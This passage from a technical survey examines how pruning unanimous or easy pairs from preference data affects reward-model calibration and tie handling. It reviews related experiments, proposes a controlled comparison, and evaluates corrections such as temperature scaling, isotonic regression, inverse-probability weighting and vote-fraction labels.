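Suppose a model scores three correct answers 2.1, 1.9 and 1.2, and two wrong ones 0.8 and −0.5. Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the order is right. But the model fails the second criterion because the gap between the weakest correct answer and the best wrong one is only 0.4, while the correct answers are spread over 0.9. Converted to probabilities, the scores give the top correct answer a 71% chance of beating the weakest correct one, but give the weakest correct answer only a 60% chance of beating the best wrong one. Malik and colleagues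 added the second criterion so that reinforcement learning rewards a chatbot more for being correct than for settling on one of several correct answers.

Rescaling the scores can't fix this failure, because it changes the gap and the spread by the same factor. Doubling the scores, for example, gives a gap of 0.8 and a spread of 1.8. The calibration error, in contrast, depends on the scale. A model can also pass both criteria and be badly overconfident. If it scores the correct answers 30, 28 and 26 and the wrong ones 20 and 10, the gap of 6 exceeds the spread of 4, but the model assigns an 88% probability to the first correct answer being better than the second. So neither the Ties score nor the ECE can replace the other.

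Both research groups tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. It scored 81.8 out of 100 on Ties, not far below the 90.6 of the best model in the list of top performers. Zhang and colleagues found that its average confidence was 76% on MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, and 84% on pairs where annotators agreed on a preference. The two tests use different kinds of ties. Ties uses answers that are equally correct, such as two colours of the rainbow, while MultiPref includes answers to open-ended questions, which can be equally good for different reasons.

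Unanimity pruning could lower a Ties score because annotators tend to agree when one answer is right and the other wrong. Suppose 90% of people prefer the most popular correct answer to the least popular one, and 97% prefer the least popular correct answer to the best wrong one. The margins that match these votes are 2.20 for the first comparison (the spread) and 3.48 for the second (the gap). The spread is 63% of the gap, so the model passes comfortably. With the three-annotator filter and per-vote labels, the spread shrinks to 0.55 and the gap to 0.65. The spread is then 84% of the gap, so a much smaller error would make the model fail.

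Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and compared two collections of data, but they didn't test unanimity pruning. Tulu has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork has 80,000 curated pairs. The table gives the Ties scores of the best model for each combination.

| Starting model | Tulu | Skywork | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, before preference training | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
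| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

The smaller, curated collection gave Ties scores similar to those of the larger one, and combining the two gave higher scores than either alone. The gain for Qwen is too large to be due to chance, but with only 102 prompts, a difference of a few points may be due to chance. The collections also differ in their prompts and label sources, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

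How a model is trained can matter as much as its data. When the Tulu model was trained on the Tulu data, going from one pass to three raised the Ties score from 51.7 to 58.2 at a moderate learning rate but lowered it from 40.3 to 31.1 at a high one. Pruning could therefore change the Ties score just by reducing the number of training steps.

### Training with ties

Developers often discard near-ties before training. Chen and colleagues note that the Llama 3 team dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO, and that the Qwen2 team paired the response its reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Chen and colleagues ran DPO with and without near-ties to find out what is lost by discarding them.

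For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model translated each sentence 32 times, and an automatic metric scored the results against a reference translation. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly better one labelled as the winner. One language pair had about 16,000 pairs of each kind, and another had about 800 of each.

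For summaries, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a full dataset of human comparisons, then treated the pair with the smallest reward margin for each prompt as a tie, which covered about 15% of the pairs. The model had already trained on those pairs, so their labels may have influenced which ones counted as ties. The paper defines the margin as the winner's reward minus the loser's. If the researchers took the lowest value instead of the one nearest zero, some of these "ties" were pairs where the model preferred the summary the annotator rejected.

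Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse in nearly every comparison between chatbots that had drifted equally far from the starting model. It also kept the chatbots closer to that model. Chen and colleagues explain the second effect with a formula for the ideal result of DPO, in which training multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

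where p is the true share of people who prefer it. For a tie, p is 0.5, so the factor is 1 and the odds should stay as they were. The effect was strongest in translation, where half the pairs were ties.

They then replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with Davidson's and with Rao and Kupper's. With either formula, they could add the tied pairs without making the chatbot worse, and the chatbot still stayed closer to the starting model.

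The table compares these methods by the force that the training loss from one tie exerts on a margin of 2. A positive force widens the margin. Both tie models use the paper's setting, in which equally good answers tie half the time.

| Treatment of the tie | Force on the margin |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 0 |
| Labelled as a win for the favoured answer | 0.12 |
| Counted as half a vote for each answer | −0.38 |
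| Davidson's model | −0.23 |
| Rao and Kupper's model | −0.67 |

When the winner's label on a tied pair is close to random, it has the same average effect as giving each response half a vote. This may be why even ordinary DPO stayed closer to its starting model. A plain Bradley-Terry reward model can therefore learn small margins on ties without a separate "tie" outcome, as long as the developer keeps the tied pairs and splits each one evenly between the two responses.

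These results suggest that the effect of unanimity pruning depends on whether the filter also deletes unanimous ties. If it does, the data lose votes that keep margins near zero, so margins between equally good answers could grow. If it deletes only unanimous preferences, ties and close calls make up a larger share of the data. The experiments in which ties made up half the pairs suggest that this would make an ordinary model more cautious and less useful. Pruning may do more harm than those experiments showed, because Chen and colleagues added ties to a full set of clear pairs, whereas a unanimity filter removes clear pairs.

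The evidence for reward models is indirect. Chen and colleagues trained chatbots with DPO and used an automatic score or a model's margin to decide which pairs were ties. They had no pairs that people had called equally good, and no way to tell such pairs from those where people's tastes differed. Zhang and colleagues had pairs that people had marked as ties and pairs on which people strongly disagreed, but they didn't prune their data, so the effect of unanimity pruning on ties remains untested.

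## Testing a pruned reward model and correcting its confidence

No published study appears to have removed easy or unanimous pairs from a reward model's training data and then measured its calibration on unpruned pairs. A few experiments are similar, and their weaknesses show what a direct test would need. A developer who has already pruned the data can still try to correct the model's confidence, but each correction works only under certain conditions.

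### The closest experiments

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) has the nearest design. Gooding and Mansoor used a public collection of about 65,000 human judgements of summaries, in which some pairs had more than 20 votes. From it they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a balanced range of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs.

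The low-agreement set resembles what a unanimity filter leaves behind, and it produced clearly the least accurate model. Its scores had a rank correlation of −0.13 with expert ratings of coherence, compared with 0.35 for the high-agreement set and 0.54 for the balanced set. The balanced set also gave the highest accuracy. Gooding and Mansoor judged their models by accuracy, by correlation with expert ratings and by the summaries that language models wrote after reinforcement learning, none of which depends on whether the reward model's confidence was right.

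Two studies of image classifiers measured calibration on unpruned test images. In *Can Calibration Improve Sample Prioritization?*, Tata, Gudur and colleagues (2022) trained a network on all the training images for ten passes, then on only the images it was most uncertain about, chosen again for each pass. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Images used per pass | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
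|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.5% | 5.4 points | 82.9% |
| 30% | 73.1% | 10.8 points | 83.9% |
| 20% | 71.5% | 13.2 points | 84.7% |
| 10% | 69.7% | 14.5 points | 84.1% |

If the network was overconfident at every level, the last column equals its average confidence, which hardly changed. In that case, calibration got worse because the network was right less often. But Tata and colleagues report no ECE for a random subset, so the lost accuracy could come from choosing hard images or from training on fewer images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, accuracy fell by less than a point and ECE showed no clear trend.

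Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning*, did the reverse and dropped the images the network was least confident about. Their network's ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.59%, compared with 3.37% for the training method they started from. They also added a term to the loss that penalises any gap between confidence and accuracy, which may account for most of the improvement. People rarely disagree about how to label photographs of cats and lorries, so neither study tests what happens when a filter deletes the majority's votes and keeps the minority's.

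### A controlled comparison

A direct test would take a dataset with three independent votes per pair and train the same reward model on five versions of it:

- all the pairs;
- a random subset;
- the pairs left after deleting easy ones, meaning those with the largest absolute score gaps;
- the pairs left after deleting unanimous ones;
- the pairs left after deleting hard ones, meaning those with the smallest gaps.

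The unanimity filter sets the size of the subsets. If it keeps 40% of the pairs, the other three subsets should also contain 40%. Each pair's score gap should come from a pilot model trained on the half of the data that doesn't include that pair, so that the pair's own label can't affect whether it stays.

Comparing a pruned subset with the random subset isolates the effect of selection, because both have lost the same amount of data. Comparing a pruned subset with the full dataset mixes selection with the loss of data. Suppose the experiment gave these calibration slopes, where 1 is correct and anything lower means overconfidence:

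| Training data (majority labels) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.95 |
| Random 40% | 0.80 |
| Easy pairs removed | 0.80 |
| Unanimous pairs removed | 0.95 |

Without the random subset, a developer would wrongly conclude that removing easy pairs causes overconfidence and that removing unanimous pairs is harmless. The overconfidence in the third row comes entirely from having less data. The same overfitting occurs in the fourth row, but the unanimity filter lowers confidence by just enough to hide it. In a much larger dataset, the overfitting would shrink and the filter would leave the model underconfident.

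*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing training data, notes that random selection favours no class or level of difficulty, a property this comparison needs. The survey treats it as the reference baseline because it requires no computation beyond the selection itself and can perform competitively on large, diverse datasets. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) counted the time spent choosing data as part of the training budget and compared methods at eight budgets on each of two image datasets. In all 16 comparisons, the best results came from either some form of random sampling or training on all the data.

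The experiment should also vary the share of pairs kept. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) reports that training on difficult examples made classifiers more robust only when the subset was large enough, and that the size needed varied across ten datasets.

Margins grow during training, so every model should take the same number of steps. If that number equals one pass through the full data, a model given a 40% subset trains on each pair two and a half times. This may cause overfitting, but the random subset is repeated as often as the pruned ones. If the number instead equals one pass through the subset, the full-data model trains on only a random 40% of the pairs, so it duplicates the random-subset model.

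The developer should train each version with majority labels and with per-vote labels, using perhaps five random seeds and drawing a new random subset for each seed. That makes 50 training runs, so a small model is the practical choice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares Bradley-Terry models trained on vote fractions and on majority labels, starting from Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

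The test pairs should be a random sample of the unpruned collection, with at least six votes each. Three of those votes sort the pairs into unanimous and split groups, and the other three measure calibration within each group. Using the same votes for both purposes would make even a perfect model look overconfident on split pairs, as a pruned test set does.

This experiment can test a prediction derived from the mathematics of pruning. With three annotators and per-vote labels, the unanimity filter should produce a calibration slope of about 3 or more, provided the network fits the surviving votes. With majority labels, the slope should be much closer to 1.

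### Temperature scaling and its limit

Temperature scaling divides every margin by a constant T, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out votes. T is 1 divided by the calibration slope. A value below 1 raises confidence and a value above 1 lowers it, but the rankings stay the same. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate online content, fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured calibration on the other half. The ECE of the six general-purpose models fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

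For a pruned reward model, the held-out pairs must be a random sample of the unpruned collection. A model trained on votes from split pairs already matches the votes on other split pairs, so a sample pruned in the same way would give a temperature T of 1 and leave the model's confidence unchanged. The sample can be small, since 1,000 votes on pairs with true margins between 1 and 2 typically determine T to within 5 to 7%, by the earlier calculation of how precisely pairs determine the scale.

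The votes must also be the kind that the developer wants to predict. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that, under simplifying assumptions, fitting the temperature to majority labels makes it too low when annotators disagree. They tested this on photographs with about 51 votes each and on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 votes each. The table shows ECE measured against individual votes.

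| Temperature fitted to | Photographs (ResNet-50) | Sentences (RoBERTa-Large) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uncorrected) | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Full vote fractions | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| One random vote per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |

A single vote per item worked as well as the full set of votes, so a developer can spend the budget on more pairs instead of more votes per pair. A more flexible correction didn't help when it was fitted to the wrong target. A method that predicted a separate temperature for each photograph still had an ECE of 4.40% when Tao and colleagues fitted it to majority labels.

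For developers who have only majority labels, Tao and colleagues propose softening those labels by an amount based on the model's own average confidence. This cut the ECE on photographs to 1.57%. It is a poor fit for a model whose confidence a unanimity filter has flattened, because the target then reflects the distortion that the developer wants to remove. If the model gives the majority's answer an average probability of 60%, the method sets a target of 80% for every pair, however strongly people agree.

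Even with ideal data, one temperature can't correct every distortion. If a filter removes the pairs on which all three annotators agree, and each remaining vote is a separate label, a model that fits those votes learns the probability q = (1 + p)/3 when the true probability is p. The table shows the correct temperature for each kind of pair and the result of using 0.25 for all of them.

| True probability | Learned probability | Learned margin | True margin | Temperature needed | Probability at T = 0.25 |
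|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.7% | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 75% |
| 90% | 63.3% | 0.55 | 2.20 | 0.25 | 90% |
| 99% | 66.3% | 0.68 | 4.60 | 0.15 | 94% |

The corrected model is well calibrated when it predicts 90%, but it is overconfident on contested pairs and underconfident on the clearest ones, where it predicts six times as many dissenting votes as people cast. Its calibration slope could still be exactly 1, so the developer should check the reliability diagram after fitting.

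### Undoing the unanimity filter

Solving q = (1 + p)/3 for p gives

$$p = 3q - 1$$

This turns 56.7%, 63.3% and 66.3% back into 70%, 90% and 99%. The formula is specific to three annotators. With n annotators, the learned probability is

$$q = \frac{p - p^n}{1 - p^n - (1-p)^n}$$

which the developer can solve for p numerically.

The inversion is exact only if annotators vote independently and with the same probability p on all the pairs that the network treats alike. In an earlier example, everyone preferred A in half of a group of similar-looking pairs, and 80% of people preferred it in the other half. Pruning keeps only the contested pairs, so the network learns to predict 60%. The formula converts this to 80%, but the true average for the group is 90%.

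The inversion also triples every error in q. If the learned probability should be 66.3% but comes out one point lower, the corrected value drops from 99% to 96%. If it comes out one point higher, the corrected value is an impossible 102%. Large errors are likely with three or more answers, because no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the surviving votes. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the best-fitting model gave A 62% against B and 73% against C. The inversion turns these into 86% and 119%, but the true values are 90% and 98.8%.

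A sounder method builds the filter into the training loss, as Wang and Kim propose for selected data in general. The scores give p in the usual way, and training fits the chance of each voting pattern among the pairs that survive. If k of n annotators chose A, that chance is

$$P(k \mid \text{split}) = \frac{\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}{1 - p^n - (1-p)^n}$$

With three annotators, this equals p when two chose A and 1 − p when one did. The method is then the same as ordinary training on the majority labels of the split pairs, which explains why the effects of majority labels and the unanimity filter cancelled in the three-annotator case. With five annotators, the two effects don't cancel, and the formula gives a different loss. The network now fits the true margins, which add up across answers, so the conflict between A, B and C disappears. The method still assumes that annotators vote independently.

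The correction can't recover the information that the filter deleted. With three annotators, the remaining split pairs contain a fraction p(1 − p) of the information about the margin in the full set of votes. This is 25% when people divide evenly, 9% when 90% agree and 1% when 99% agree. The corrected margins are therefore least precise on the clear pairs, where the original distortion was greatest.

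### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression replaces the single constant of temperature scaling with a step function that can rise at any rate but never falls. It sorts held-out pairs by predicted probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the favoured answer won less often in the higher group than in the lower one. Suppose three equally large groups have predictions of 55%, 58% and 61%, and the favoured answer won 66%, 62% and 80% of the time. The first two groups would get a corrected probability of 64%, and the third 80%.

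With enough unpruned votes, this method can learn the curve p = 3q − 1 without assuming independence. It needs more votes than temperature scaling because each step depends on only part of the sample. It also needs the rankings to be mostly right, since a function that never falls can't correct a reversed preference. Fitting it to both orders of every pair makes the probabilities for A over B and B over A add up to 100%.

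Merging groups discards distinctions between pairs. In the experiments of Tao and colleagues, isotonic regression on vote fractions cut the ECE on photographs to 0.72%, half that of temperature scaling, but gave a worse Brier score (0.115 against 0.110). *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combines verdicts from several language-model judges, describes an extreme case in which an overfitted correction gave different scores the same output, so the combined score could no longer rank items. The paper's main results use beta calibration, a smooth curve with few parameters, which cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.015.

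*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applied a related method, histogram binning, to existing reward models, fitting it to half of each preference dataset. Histogram binning replaces every prediction in a bin with the observed frequency for that bin. Skywork, one of the datasets, is a curated selection of public data, so the correction fitted to it may not hold for uncurated pairs.

Any correction based only on the margin fails if the error depends on something else. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate whether a partly finished solution will lead to the right answer. These models overestimated success most for weaker language models and harder problems, and temperature scaling did not correct this adequately. The researchers instead retrained the output layer on measured success rates, so that it predicted a range for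 each solution's chance of success. A pruned reward model has a similar problem if the filter removed most coding pairs but few requests for advice. Each category then needs its own correction and its own unpruned votes.

Isotonic regression and the p = 3q − 1 formula also correct probabilities for pairs of answers, not scores for single answers. If the margins for A over B and B over C are both stretched from 0.55 to 2.20, they imply a margin of 4.39 for A over C, but correcting that margin directly will generally give a different value. These methods therefore suit a router that acts on confidence. Reinforcement learning needs one score per answer, so it requires temperature scaling or retraining.

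### Weighting the survivors

A developer can also retrain the model instead of correcting the finished one, with each remaining vote weighted by 1 divided by the probability that the filter would keep it. If the filter kept half of the pairs labelled A and all of those labelled B, a weight of 2 on the A pairs restores the original odds. This method works only if the developer knows these probabilities and none of them is zero.

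A unanimity filter removes every pair on which all annotators agree. With three annotators, each remaining pair has at most two votes for A, so no weighting of whole pairs can raise A's share of the votes above two thirds. Weighting individual votes could raise it further. If 90% of people prefer A, the filter keeps 19% of votes for A and 99% of votes for B, so weights of 5.3 and 1.01 would restore A's share to 90%. But calculating those weights requires already knowing the 90% figure, which the model is supposed to learn. A strict cut-off that removes pairs with large score gaps causes a similar problem, because it leaves no clear pairs to weight.

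Keeping a random share of the easy pairs avoids this, as long as the developer records the share. The table covers 1,000 pairs, each judged by three annotators, on which 90% of people prefer A. The filter keeps every split pair and a random share of the unanimous ones, and weights each unanimous pair it keeps by 1 divided by that share. The last column shows how many randomly chosen pairs would estimate A's share of the votes as precisely as the kept pairs do.

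| Unanimous pairs kept | Pairs left | A's share without weights | A's share with weights | Equivalent number of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 277 | 64.3% | 90% | 36 |
| 10% | 343 | 71.1% | 90% | 292 |
| 25% | 453 | 78.1% | 90% | 552 |

Keeping the easy pairs without weighting them leaves much of the bias. Keeping very few of them makes the weights so large that a handful of pairs determines the result, a danger Wang and Kim also describe. But at 25%, the weighted sample is more precise than a random subset of the same size, because split pairs are more informative than unanimous ones. The best share to keep depends on how strongly people agree, so these figures don't apply to every dataset.

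### Training on vote fractions

If four of five annotators chose A, a developer can train on a label of 0.8 instead of 1. The average loss is the same as when each vote is a separate label, so this removes the overconfidence that majority labels cause. It can't correct for a filter that removes unanimous pairs, because the vote fractions on the remaining pairs are distorted too, so the unanimous pairs have to stay in the dataset.

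Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, compared vote-based labels with majority labels on handwritten digits, using about six annotators per image and six random seeds. They measured the distance between predicted and human label distributions, which is zero for a perfect match. For their strongest network, LeNet, training on vote-based labels cut this distance from 1.66 to 0.67 on images that split the annotators. On unanimous images, the distance was 0.18 with either kind of label. Averaging over all the images would have hidden this difference. The networks were small, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to language, where people disagree for other reasons.

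### From symptom to cause

Poor calibration can have causes other than pruning. For example, mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data may explain the slight underconfidence that Bai and colleagues found. A developer should therefore measure each symptom below on unpruned pairs, then check whether it also appears in a model trained on a random subset the same size as the pruned dataset.

| Symptom | Likely cause in the pruning | Check |
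|---|---|---|
| Flat probabilities: a slope well above 1, or few predictions above 67% with three annotators | A unanimity filter with per-vote labels, or a filter that keeps surprising labels | Restore a random share of the unanimous pairs with weights, retrain, and see whether the slope falls towards 1 |
| Inflated margins: a slope below 1 | A filter that deletes labels the pilot finds unlikely, majority labels, or overfitting to a small subset | Test against individual votes, and count how often the deleted labels contradicted the pilot |
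| Reversed preferences: accuracy below 50% on some kinds of pair | A filter that deletes low-loss labels, or a pilot trained on the pairs it scored | Compare win rates before and after filtering, then repeat the selection with a pilot trained on other pairs |
| Poor tie spread: equally good answers differ in score almost as much as right and wrong ones | Loss of unanimous right-against-wrong pairs, or deletion of ties | Compare Ties scores with the random-subset model, since rescaling can't change whether a model passes |
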